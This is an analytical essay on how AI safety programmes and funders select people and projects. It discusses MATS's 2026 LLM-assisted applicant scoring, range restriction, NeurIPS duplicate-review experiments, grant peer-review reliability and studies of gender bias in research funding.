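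One of the corrections was for **range restriction**, the weakening of a correlation when only people who already scored well are observed. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.40 with performance among all applicants, and an employer hires the tenth with the highest scores. The scores of those hired are much closer together, with a standard deviation only 41% as large as among all applicants. If *r* is the correlation among applicants and *u* is this ratio of 0.41, the correlation among the people hired is

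*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²) = 0.18.

The test is as good as before, but the employer sees less than half of its validity.

Researchers can reverse this calculation if they know *u*, but they often have to estimate it because they have no scores for rejected applicants. Some studies test applicants and follow those who get the job. Others test existing staff, whose scores are probably less restricted because the employer hired many of them on other grounds. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier researchers had applied the restriction found in studies of applicants to studies of existing staff, which made the corrected correlations too high.

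Sackett and colleagues concluded that selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The ranking of methods also changed, and structured interviews may be the best predictor, ahead of cognitive ability, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers mark the answers by the same standard. *Predictive Validity of Interviewer Post-interview Notes on Candidates' Job Outcomes* describes the advantage of structured over unstructured interviews as one of the most consistent findings in this research.

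Critics think the revision went too far. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that cognitive tests show similar raw correlations in both kinds of study, which suggests that the range restriction is similar too. Sackett's team responds in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that restriction among existing staff is often negligible, and that part of the disagreement comes from loose terminology, including its own. A review of tests for medical and other health courses, *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, describes the size of the correction as actively debated. Sackett's side would raise a raw correlation by up to about 30%, while the critics would raise it by 30% to more than 70%.

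One side would correct a raw correlation of 0.25 to at most 0.33, and the other to perhaps 0.43. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that a test accounts for, so even a test with a correlation of 0.43 would account for only 18%. The dispute matters for choosing between methods, but neither side's figures would justify relying on a single test.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI safety. The studies cover many jobs with clearer duties than research, and a work test for researchers may predict performance better or worse than the average work test. MATS has the most detailed public data in the field.

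### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, the summer programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The mentors work in "streams", each with its own research agenda.

The data come from a website dated 10 May 2026, apparently an internal analysis by MATS (2026) for planning its autumn selection. It covers five cohorts in 31 short analyses, with labels such as A1 and C2. It is unsigned and not peer-reviewed. Its notes mention a type of instruction file used with the coding tool Claude Code, so an AI system may have done some of the work. The text contradicts the tables in several places, and the tables are probably more reliable. MATS's public pages confirm the programme's size, the several stages of assessment and the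 ranking by mentors, but not the analysis itself, and they don't mention scoring by a language model.

The numbers at each stage are in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by the streams | 804 | 36% |
| At least one stream showed interest | 519 | 24% |
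| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

In the first stage, a large language model removed applicants who clearly fell short and recommended for or against each remaining applicant for each stream. In the second, a language model scored their materials against rubrics, and a composite score largely decided who advanced. In the third, applicants chose streams, and the streams reviewed and ranked them, often after interviews or work tests. The second stage removed 1,187 people, and for most of them the decision depended on the model's scores. In earlier cohorts, the streams reviewed their own applicants, with some central review added in the cohort just before this one.

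### Scoring one applicant

For the empirical track, which covers experimental research on AI models, MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the full formula:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). MATS also multiplies the research skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

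Suppose an applicant has published research in a neighbouring field, and every part is scored from 0 to 4, the same range as the composite. The applicant gets 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 3 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills.

| Component | Calculation | Contribution to the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 | 0.50 × 2.55 = 1.275 |
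| Technical execution | 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.80 | 0.35 × 2.80 = 0.980 |
| Soft skills | 3 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.450 |
| Total | | 2.705 |

The composite would be 2.93 if the evaluator had labeled the same research directly relevant, and 2.33 if it had labeled the research distant. The choice among the three labels can therefore change this applicant's composite by 0.60 points, as much as the full four-point range in soft skills.

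MATS chose the weights by judgement. In MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, weights fitted to the streams' actual choices had an AUC of 0.71, against 0.67 for the original weights. Weighting all five scores equally did just as well as the original weights, so the exact weights seem to matter little. Machine-learning engineering, which makes up 17.5% of the composite, seemed to add nothing to the fitted prediction of who would be ranked. But only 65 of the 480 people in this comparison were ranked, so this could easily be chance.

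### Does the composite predict whom mentors want?

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite score predicted whether at least one stream would rank an applicant with an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. Among the 791 who got past the gate, the AUC was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72).

The higher figure is partly circular, because streams could rank only people who reached them, and the composite largely decided who did. If MATS had given applicants random scores and passed the top 791 to the streams, and the streams had then ranked 147 of them at random, the AUC among all applicants would still have been about 0.79, because everyone screened out would count as a correctly predicted failure. The actual screening was less strict, so the comparison isn't exact, but an AUC of 0.82 is much weaker evidence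 than it looks.

The lower figure, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, is a better test. Range restriction probably makes it somewhat too low for the full applicant pool, since many of the weakest applicants are missing. It may also be inflated, because mentors saw the language model's recommendations before they ranked anyone, according to MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*. Those recommendations came from an earlier stage than the composite, but both drew on the same applications, so some of the agreement between the composite and the mentors may come from mentors following the model.

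MATS recommends a hard floor on the composite score because, it says, streams almost never rank the lowest scorers. The table in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* doesn't support this. Of the people past the gate, streams ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. A floor at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked people in the table. Some low scorers reached the streams through special routes, such as one mentor's separate selection process. MATS could exempt those routes and apply the floor to everyone else, but it would first need to show that streams almost never rank low scorers admitted in the normal way.

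Streams could also ask for a research-taste test, in which applicants evaluate a fictional research direction. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to do next, and the employers MATS interviewed considered it perhaps the most important skill to develop. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the test had an AUC of 0.63 among the 393 people who took it, compared with 0.62 for the composite among the same people.

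The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so they seem to measure different things. Using both raised the AUC to 0.67, although the confidence interval for the improvement just includes zero. Streams ranked 47% of the people whose results exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose results fell below expectations. They ranked only 3 of the 24 people whom MATS had flagged for cheating with AI, although those 24 scored as well on average as the top group. This suggests that the streams looked at the test results, which would have influenced the same decisions the test was being used to predict.

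### Does anything predict how fellows perform?

MATS's analysis contains no direct evidence on whether the full composite predicts how well fellows perform once a mentor has chosen them. Mentors rate fellows during the programme, and the summer 2026 fellows had no ratings when MATS did the analysis. MATS did apply a cruder version of the AI scoring to old résumés from two earlier cohorts. Those scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings, compared with about 17% for the central review used at the time. MATS cautions against drawing conclusions from this because the cruder version left out much of the new rubric.

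For earlier cohorts, MATS compared mentors' ratings of fellows with what it knew about them when they applied, such as education, coding scores and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence and publications. The table shows these results, from MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, and those for a standard coding test, from MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*.

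| Cohort | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with later ratings | Variation in ratings explained by all application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% (67 fellows) |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% (55 fellows) |

The summary on the website says that application features explain "at most ~25%" of the variation, but the figures of 34% and 26% are higher. The real predictive power may still be below 25%, because a regression with many features and few people fits partly by chance. MATS seems to have used roughly nine features for the later two cohorts. With nine features, random numbers would explain about 14% of the variation among 67 fellows. A standard adjustment for this reduces 34% to about 23%, 26% to about 12%, and 8% to zero. Range restriction has the opposite effect,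 lowering the figures, because all of these fellows had already passed selection.

These estimates come from too few fellows to establish how predictable performance is, but they make it unlikely that MATS could reliably rank its strongest applicants from their forms and test scores. MATS concludes that it can at best hope to identify people who are unlikely to succeed.

### Why a test can seem useless among the people it helped to choose

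The coding test predicted admission but had no positive relationship with later ratings. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight. An invented example shows why a reason to give the test less weight isn't necessarily a reason to drop it.

Suppose 16 people apply to a fellowship, one for each combination of coding and research scores from 1 to 4. Their later performance equals their coding score plus twice their research score. Among all 16, the correlation between coding and performance is 0.45. The fellowship doesn't know this, and it admits everyone whose two scores add up to at least 6.

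| Coding score | Research score | Later performance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |

Among these six fellows, average performance is 10 at each coding score (4, 3 and 2), so the correlation between coding score and performance is zero. The fellowship admits weak coders only if they are strong researchers, which hides the benefit of coding.

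If the fellowship dropped the coding test, chose by research score alone and broke ties at random, the average performance of its six fellows would fall from 10 to 9.8. If it kept the test but gave it half the weight of the research score, the average would rise to 10.2. So a zero correlation between test scores and performance among those admitted can mean that the test is useful but has too much weight.

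Range restriction could be hiding a weak relationship between coding scores and later performance among MATS applicants, but probably not a strong one. Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation among fellows of about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.05. Suppose the selectors' overall judgement had a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, and the coding test influenced that judgement strongly enough to produce the AUC of 0.70 in cohort 8.0. A correlation of 0.30 between coding and performance among applicants would then shrink to about 0.17 among fellows, which is hard to reconcile with the data. A correlation of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.05, which is just about possible.

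The summer 2026 data offer a little evidence for the test. MATS let 14 people past the gate because of their coding scores, although their composite scores were too low. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had passed normally. Both groups are tiny, and rankings again measure what mentors want.

The surest way to find out would be to admit some applicants with low coding scores at random and see how they do. Few fellowships would give up places for this, but some have come close by being less selective. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that application scores for a student fellowship in effective altruism, a neighbouring field, didn't predict later engagement. In two of its five cohorts, the fellowship admitted about 15 of some 40 people it interviewed, so range restriction may have been strong. It admitted most applicants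 in the spring cohorts, so range restriction is a less convincing explanation there, though the range could still have been narrow if mainly strong people applied.

### Are mentors' judgements a good measure of merit?

Mentors' rankings and ratings, which everything so far treats as the right answer, are imperfect. A ranking depends on a stream's needs and number of places, so an excellent applicant can go unranked because others fit the projects better. MATS found that interpretability streams gave particular weight to mathematics and research skills, while control streams preferred software engineering and soft skills, so a single composite score for all streams was bound to be a compromise. Applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation also had an advantage in the rankings.

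Mentors rate fellows on four qualities: skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings. MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. This is probably at least part of the explanation, because one would expect technical skill and commitment to the mission to diverge more often than the ratings do. Good researchers may also be good at several of these things.

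Ratings can also depend on the project, the mentor's strictness and how well the mentor and fellow get on. This makes any selection method seem less predictive than it is. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* explains, in a discussion of medical school interviews, that an imprecise measure of the outcome lowers the observed correlation. If mentors' ratings had a reliability of 0.5, a test that correlated 0.40 with fellows' real quality would correlate only 0.40 × √0.5 = 0.28 with the ratings.

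Mentors aren't neutral observers either. They picked these fellows, and a low rating might suggest that they picked badly or supervised badly.

Reviewers also score the research plans that MATS fellows write during the programme, but MATS reports that these scores correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings. Publications are another measure of performance, and are easier to count. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that reviewers' scores for applicants' past publications were among the more consistent predictors of both mentors' ratings and later publications. However, people who have published before may be more likely to publish again, whether or not their work improves safety. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, so publication counts don't allow a fair comparison between cohorts.

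The ratings can't easily show whether selection has improved, either. In *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a commenter from within MATS says that mentors' ratings have consistently risen as the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. But MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for four successive cohorts, at best a slight and uneven rise. Mentors may judge fellows against recent fellows, which would keep average ratings flat even if each cohort were better than the last. Or tougher selection may have added little because applicants near the top are so hard to tell apart.

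### What applications cost the applicants

More tests give an employer more information but take more of applicants' time. MATS expected the general form for summer 2026 to take one to two hours. For the following winter's programme, MATS advises applicants to set aside a few hours for the first stage, which includes two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance in the empirical track spend another three to five hours on a coding assessment. Applicants then answer questions for each stream, and mentors may add their own interviews and work tests. An older MATS page describes one stream's work test as about 12 hours of research.

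If everyone who applied for summer 2026 spent an hour and a half on the form, and each of the 804 people who reached the streams spent another ten hours on tests and answers, applicants would have spent roughly 11,300 hours. That is about 90 hours, or more than two weeks of full-time work, for each of the 126 offers. People who received no offer would have spent most of those hours.

Some of the time applicants spend on tests does little to improve selection. In MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the coding score to the composite raised the AUC by only 0.01 among 676 people past the gate, and the confidence interval includes zero, so there may be no improvement at all. If each of them spent an hour and a half on the test, that was about 1,000 hours of work. Practising for a test or writing a research proposal can be useful in itself, but applicants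 could probably use the time better.

Putting long tests last reduces the total time applicants spend, since fewer people have to take them. It also means that evaluators reject the most people in the quick early stages, when they have the least information. Giving everyone a 12-hour work test would have taken the summer 2026 applicants more than 26,000 hours in total.

METR pays for its work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and covers travel and accommodation. Payment makes it easier for people without savings to take part, and it gives the employer a reason not to set tests it doesn't need. Even with pay, someone with a job or young children may be unable to spend two days at another organisation's office, and an employed applicant would probably have to resign before a four-week trial.

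The burden is greater for people who need several attempts. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again and lets some of them reuse their earlier answers. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that in summer 2026, streams ranked 15% of returning applicants and 6% of first-time applicants. Most of this gap arose in the early stages, and it was much smaller among applicants who reached the streams. Returning applicants may have improved since their last attempt, learned how the process works, or been stronger than average to begin with. If knowing the process helps, applicants who can keep applying have an advantage over equally good ones who can't.

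## How often would a second panel reach the same decision?

When a rejected applicant reapplies and succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the applicant improved or the evaluators judged differently. Researchers can measure how much evaluators differ by giving the same work to two separate groups at the same time. It is unclear whether any AI safety funder has published such an experiment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's three tracks slightly resemble one, but they had different aims. The best evidence comes from a machine-learning conference and from government science funders.

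### Two committees for the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited an experiment they ran in 2014 as chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random and area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise.

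The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment after submissions had grown more than fivefold. They duplicated a tenth of the papers, chosen at random, and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The area chairs in 2014 knew which papers were duplicates, but the 2021 committees did not. The papers' authors knew in 2021 because they had to answer both sets of reviews.

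| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both committees rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| The committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

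The 23% and the 50.6% are based on the same 203 papers. Each 2021 committee accepted about 200 papers, but only 99 were accepted by both. So about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had used different reviewers. The 2014 figure is much less certain, since each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38% to 64%.

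Some authors in 2021 put more effort into defending the copy with the better scores, which could have made the committees disagree more. In 50 cases they commented only on that copy. But the conference accepted just two of those papers, so these cases can't explain much of the disagreement. Less extreme differences in effort might explain a little more.

### Merit plus error

A simple model shows what to expect when two panels partly agree:

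score = merit + error

Suppose merit and error both follow a bell curve, and each panel's errors are unrelated to merit and to the other panel's errors. The correlation between the two panels' scores is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from merit. If the correlation is 0.5, merit and error contribute equally to that variation.

That is a realistic value for grant review. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders and estimated that an application's average score had a reliability between 0.50 and 0.65. They had no duplicate panels, which they say are usually too expensive, so they estimated reliability from how much individual reviewers agreed with each other.

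*Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) shows that under this model, the rate of selection errors depends only on the reliability of the scores and the share of applicants selected. The table applies the model to two panels whose scores correlate at 0.5. Scores are in standard deviations above the average proposal.

| | 25% funded | 7.5% funded |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed for funding | 0.67 | 1.44 |
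| Average first score of funded proposals | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Their average score from a second panel | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Funded proposals that the second panel would also fund | 48% | 29% |
| The same share if both panels chose at random | 25% | 7.5% |
| All proposals on which the panels disagree | 26% | 11% |

Proposals that win funding are usually both good and lucky. A second panel would see the same merit, but the luck would not carry over, so winners' scores would fall, on average, halfway back to the average of all proposals. When a funder supports 25% of proposals, the typical winner's second score would be just below the funding cutoff. When it supports 7.5%, that score would be far below the cutoff, and only about three in ten winners would win again.

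The more selective a funder is, the more arbitrary each acceptance becomes, even though two panels would disagree about fewer proposals overall. At a 7.5% acceptance rate, the panels would reach the same decision on 89% of proposals, mostly because both reject nearly everything. A funder could truthfully report 89% agreement even though a second panel would replace most of its grants.

UK AISI funded about 7.5% of applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, and MATS made offers to about 6% of its summer 2026 applicants. But the calculation is only an illustration and does not measure how consistent any AI safety funder is, because the correlation of 0.5 comes from elsewhere and both organisations selected in several stages, with different information at each.

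In this model, a bias that both panels share counts as merit.

### What happens when a conference gets stricter

Beygelzimer and colleagues checked how their results would change if the conference were stricter or more lenient. Area chairs had marked which decisions could easily go the other way, so the researchers could move those papers up or down. They also looked at the small group of papers that committees chose for talks. The table compares their results with those from the simple model, using the correlation of 0.59 between the two committees' final scores.

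| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would leave out | Simple model | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 43% | 40% | 66% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 51% | 49% | 77% |
| 16.0% | 63% | 55% | 84% |
| 3.1% (talks only) | 89% | 74% | 97% |

The model predicts agreement well at the actual acceptance rate and slightly above it, but overestimates agreement about the very best papers. Committees chose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience, so they may have disagreed about more than quality. They agreed on only three papers for talks, so chance could also explain much of the overestimate.

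Random decisions would also disagree more often at a lower acceptance rate. Even allowing for this, stricter versions of the conference did worse. The actual decisions were 35% better than chance, compared with 25% at an acceptance rate of 16% and 8% for talks. Accepting more papers brought no further improvement over chance.

### Re-reviewing grant proposals

A grant proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, so reviewers might disagree about it more than about a finished paper. In 1981 Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon tested this with 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 25 funded and 25 rejected from each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics). They sent each proposal to about four new reviewers.

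The average scores from the old and new reviewers correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, slightly higher than at NeurIPS. The researchers ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each set of scores, and counted a "reversal" when a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. They found reversals for 25% of proposals, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They concluded that a proposal's outcome depended about half on the proposal and its author and half on which reviewers it happened to get.

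Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that these were not reversed decisions. NSF staff decided what to fund, and they also read the reviewers' comments. In economics, a panel advised them as well, and the experiment did not repeat that step. Half the proposals in the sample had been funded, although NSF funded only 36% to 41% of new proposals in these fields in 1975. Harnad also argued that counting reversals made the results more dramatic but added no information to the correlations.

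The model supports this last objection. With half of the proposals above the line, correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 would produce reversals in 27% to 30% of cases, close to what the researchers found. But the objection is to how they presented the result, and the correlations still imply that many borderline proposals would change places.

In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported much less agreement after recreating the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals. They estimated the reliability of a single reviewer's score at zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.14.

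Erosheva, Martinková and Lee strongly disagree in *When zero may not be zero* (2021). All 25 proposals had won NIH funding, some of them after revision, so they came from roughly the top 18%, which is severe range restriction. Using data on all kinds of proposals from NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, Erosheva and colleagues found reliabilities above 0.6, presumably for the average of about three reviewers. They also showed that with so few reviewers per proposal, estimated reliability can be zero when the true reliability is higher.

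Range restriction probably explains most of Pier's result, but perhaps not all. If the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.6, a single reviewer's score has a reliability of about 0.33. Keeping only the 18% of proposals with the best average scores would reduce the single-reviewer figure to about 0.21, which is still above Pier's confidence interval. Keeping the 18% with the most merit would reduce it to about 0.10, inside the interval. The real selection was probably somewhere between these two.

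The critics are right that NIH review isn't arbitrary across all proposals. However, NIH and similar agencies usually draw the funding line between the top 10% and the top 20%, so they need to tell strong proposals apart. A January 2025 review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, describes an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants in which better scores predicted more citations and patents. A reanalysis by other researchers found that scores had this predictive power only in the top 2%. Among grants in the top 20%, the AUC was only 0.54, barely better than guessing.

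### Does discussion make panels more consistent?

The NIH experiment suggests that discussing proposals brings members of a panel into closer agreement, but does not make panel decisions more consistent than individual scores. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

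At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews to 0.586 after the authors had responded and the reviewers had discussed the papers. Reaching a consensus may make a panel feel confident, but it doesn't show that another panel would agree.

Reviewers on the same committee may also have influenced one another in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in scores came from merit and half from individual opinion. If three reviewers on each committee had formed their opinions independently, the committees' average scores should have correlated at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55.

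### Why reviewers disagree

Some reviewers may score more harshly than others. In the NIH experiment, each reviewer's scores were consistent with the weaknesses that reviewer had listed, but different reviewers gave widely different scores for the same number of weaknesses (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*).

General harshness seems to explain much less in larger datasets. In the 2014 NeurIPS scores, it accounted for about 9% of the variation, compared with about 46% each for merit and individual opinion. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every Norwegian reviewer's usual harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. An overall correction would not account for a reviewer who is harsher about some kinds of weakness than others.

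Reviewers may also disagree because they value different things. The 2021 NeurIPS chairs asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, and the co-authors disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time. They presumably knew these papers better than any reviewer could, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Some probably cared more about originality and others about rigour or usefulness.

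Panels can also disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. In some of the disputed NeurIPS cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The two committees also flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethical review, but only three papers were flagged by both. The instructions left reviewers unsure what to flag, so the small overlap doesn't measure knowledge alone. It is still a warning for AI safety funders, who need evaluators to notice when a project could do harm.

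Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement in expert reviews than in reviews by general panel members, although they had predicted that experts would agree more. Experts may notice problems that informed people disagree about, or funders may send them the hardest cases.

The rest is chance, such as a reviewer's mood or the proposal they read just before. Hesselberg and colleagues couldn't separate chance from lasting differences of opinion, because that would have required the same person to score the same application twice. The NeurIPS chairs couldn't separate them either. They asked the area chairs and senior area chairs about disputed papers and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the respondents called the paper borderline and said there was no real disagreement. In 45% they sided with their own committee, and in 7% with the other one.

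### Is disagreement useful?

Harnad thinks some disagreement is healthy and that a funder can learn something about a proposal from it. In a later comment, *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, Cole argued that low agreement reflects a lack of consensus at the frontier of every science, not a fault in peer review. His argument probably applies to AI safety, where researchers disagree about which approaches could work at all.

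But a funder that looks only at average scores will miss disagreements between reviewers. A proposal scored 9 and 3 has the same average as one scored 6 and 6, although the first might be a breakthrough or a serious mistake. If the funder reads the reviewers' reasons, it may learn that one of them found a fatal flaw, or that they want different kinds of research.

Even reasonable disagreement can produce arbitrary decisions. If half of all qualified reviewers would support a proposal and half would reject it, all for good reasons, then a funder who asks only one of them gives the applicant the same chance as a coin toss. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly argue that a panel process is unreliable if a plausible change of reviewers would reverse the decision, even when every review is sound. Averaging more independent reviews helps, but takes more time.

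Cortes and Lawrence offer a better defence of inconsistency, which is that if evaluators are going to make mistakes anyway, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that the same kind of work doesn't lose every time. Lawrence later made this his main conclusion in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*. The argument is good when applicants can try elsewhere. A paper that one NeurIPS committee rejected in 2021 had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. But in AI safety, where one funder provides over half of the money and many evaluators know each other, a rejected applicant may have few independent second chances.

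### Can panels at least reject the worst?

Another defence of panels is that they reliably reject bad work, even if they can't rank good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. The NeurIPS results look similar, as the second committee rejected 85% of the papers the first had rejected and accepted 49% of those it had accepted.

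Much of this difference arises because each committee rejected far more papers than it accepted, so the same number of disagreements makes up a smaller share of the rejections. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees that decided at random would agree on 77% of rejections, which is not much lower than the 85% the actual committees agreed on.

Later citations provide some evidence that reviewers can recognise weak work. Cortes and Lawrence found no clear correlation between scores and citations among the accepted 2014 papers (0.05), but a weak one among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). The narrower range of scores among the accepted papers may explain some of the difference. Citations are also a poor measure of quality, and of safety value in particular.

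In the merit-plus-error model, a funder that supports 7.5% of proposals gives fewer than 4% of its grants to proposals of below-average merit, but it also rejects 56% of the proposals that truly belong in the top 7.5%. A funder that supports 25% rejects 39% of the true top quarter. These are best-case figures, since they apply only if panels reward real merit and have no shared bias.

A panel can be good at avoiding bad grants and still miss most of the best proposals. The most successful paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 was later cited more than all but two of the papers the conference accepted.

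## Which people and ideas do evaluators systematically favour?

Experiments with duplicate panels can't reveal a bias that evaluators share, because the second panel repeats it. Researchers instead compare how evaluators rate people with similar publications, or put different names on the same work. They disagree about whether these comparisons are fair. Nearly all of this research comes from outside AI safety.

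### Gender, race and nationality

In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council awarded postdoctoral fellowships to 16 of 62 male applicants (26%) and 4 of 52 female applicants (8%). Wennerås and Wold, two medical researchers in Gothenburg, won access to the reviewers' scores in court. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997) compared those scores with what the applicants had published.

Five reviewers scored each applicant from 0 to 4 for competence, the relevance of the proposal and the quality of its methods. The council then multiplied the three scores. Women scored 5% to 10% lower than men on each criterion. Multiplying widened the gap, so women's average final score was 19% lower than men's (13.8 against 17.0).

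Wennerås and Wold measured productivity in impact points. A paper in a journal whose average paper gets three citations a year is worth three points, and the average applicant had 40. Leaving out a small bonus for a recommendation letter, their main model was:

competence score = 2.09 + 0.0033 × impact points + 0.21 if male + 0.22 if connected to a committee member

| Applicant with 40 impact points | Predicted competence score |
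|---|---|
| Woman, no connection | 2.22 |
| Man, no connection | 2.43 |
| Woman with a connection | 2.44 |
| Man with a connection | 2.65 |

A woman needed about 64 extra impact points (0.21 ÷ 0.0033) to match a man's score, which led to the famous claim that women had to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man. The multiple is so large partly because each impact point added only 0.0033 to the score. If each point had added half as much, the same gap of 0.21 would have meant that women had to be more than four times as productive. The gap itself is a better guide to how differently the reviewers treated men and women.

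Ulf Sandström, in *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, reproduced the calculations from the council's archives but disputes what they show. Laboratory researchers published often and in international journals, while people in behavioural and social medicine often used national journals and reports. Wennerås and Wold included committees and fields in their model, but they seem to have treated an impact point as equally meaningful in every field. When Sandström accounts for these differences, the gender effect largely disappears. *Reproducibility* (Sandström, 2024), which describes his dataset, reports errors in the original data and, after adjustment, a disadvantage for men. If the direction of the gap depends on how a researcher adjusts for field, we can't tell from these 114 applicants whether evaluators favoured either gender.

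Sandström and Martin Hällsten also studied the same council about ten years after the original paper. They again found that connections helped, but women now did slightly better than men, according to *Gender differences in research performance and its impact on careers*, which concludes that the council must have changed its policy. If Sandström's reanalysis is right, the original gap may instead have been smaller than people thought.

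A change in Canadian health funding is a better test of where a gap might come from. *Gender inequities in medical research funding is driving an exodus of women* explains that in 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research split its grants into two programmes, one that concentrated on the proposed research and one that also judged the researcher. Holly Witteman and colleagues found that women's success rate was 0.9 percentage points lower than men's when reviewers focused on the research and 4.0 points lower when they focused on the researcher. Only the second gap was statistically significant, which is why *The status of academic interventional radiologists in Germany* describes success rates in the first programme as no different.

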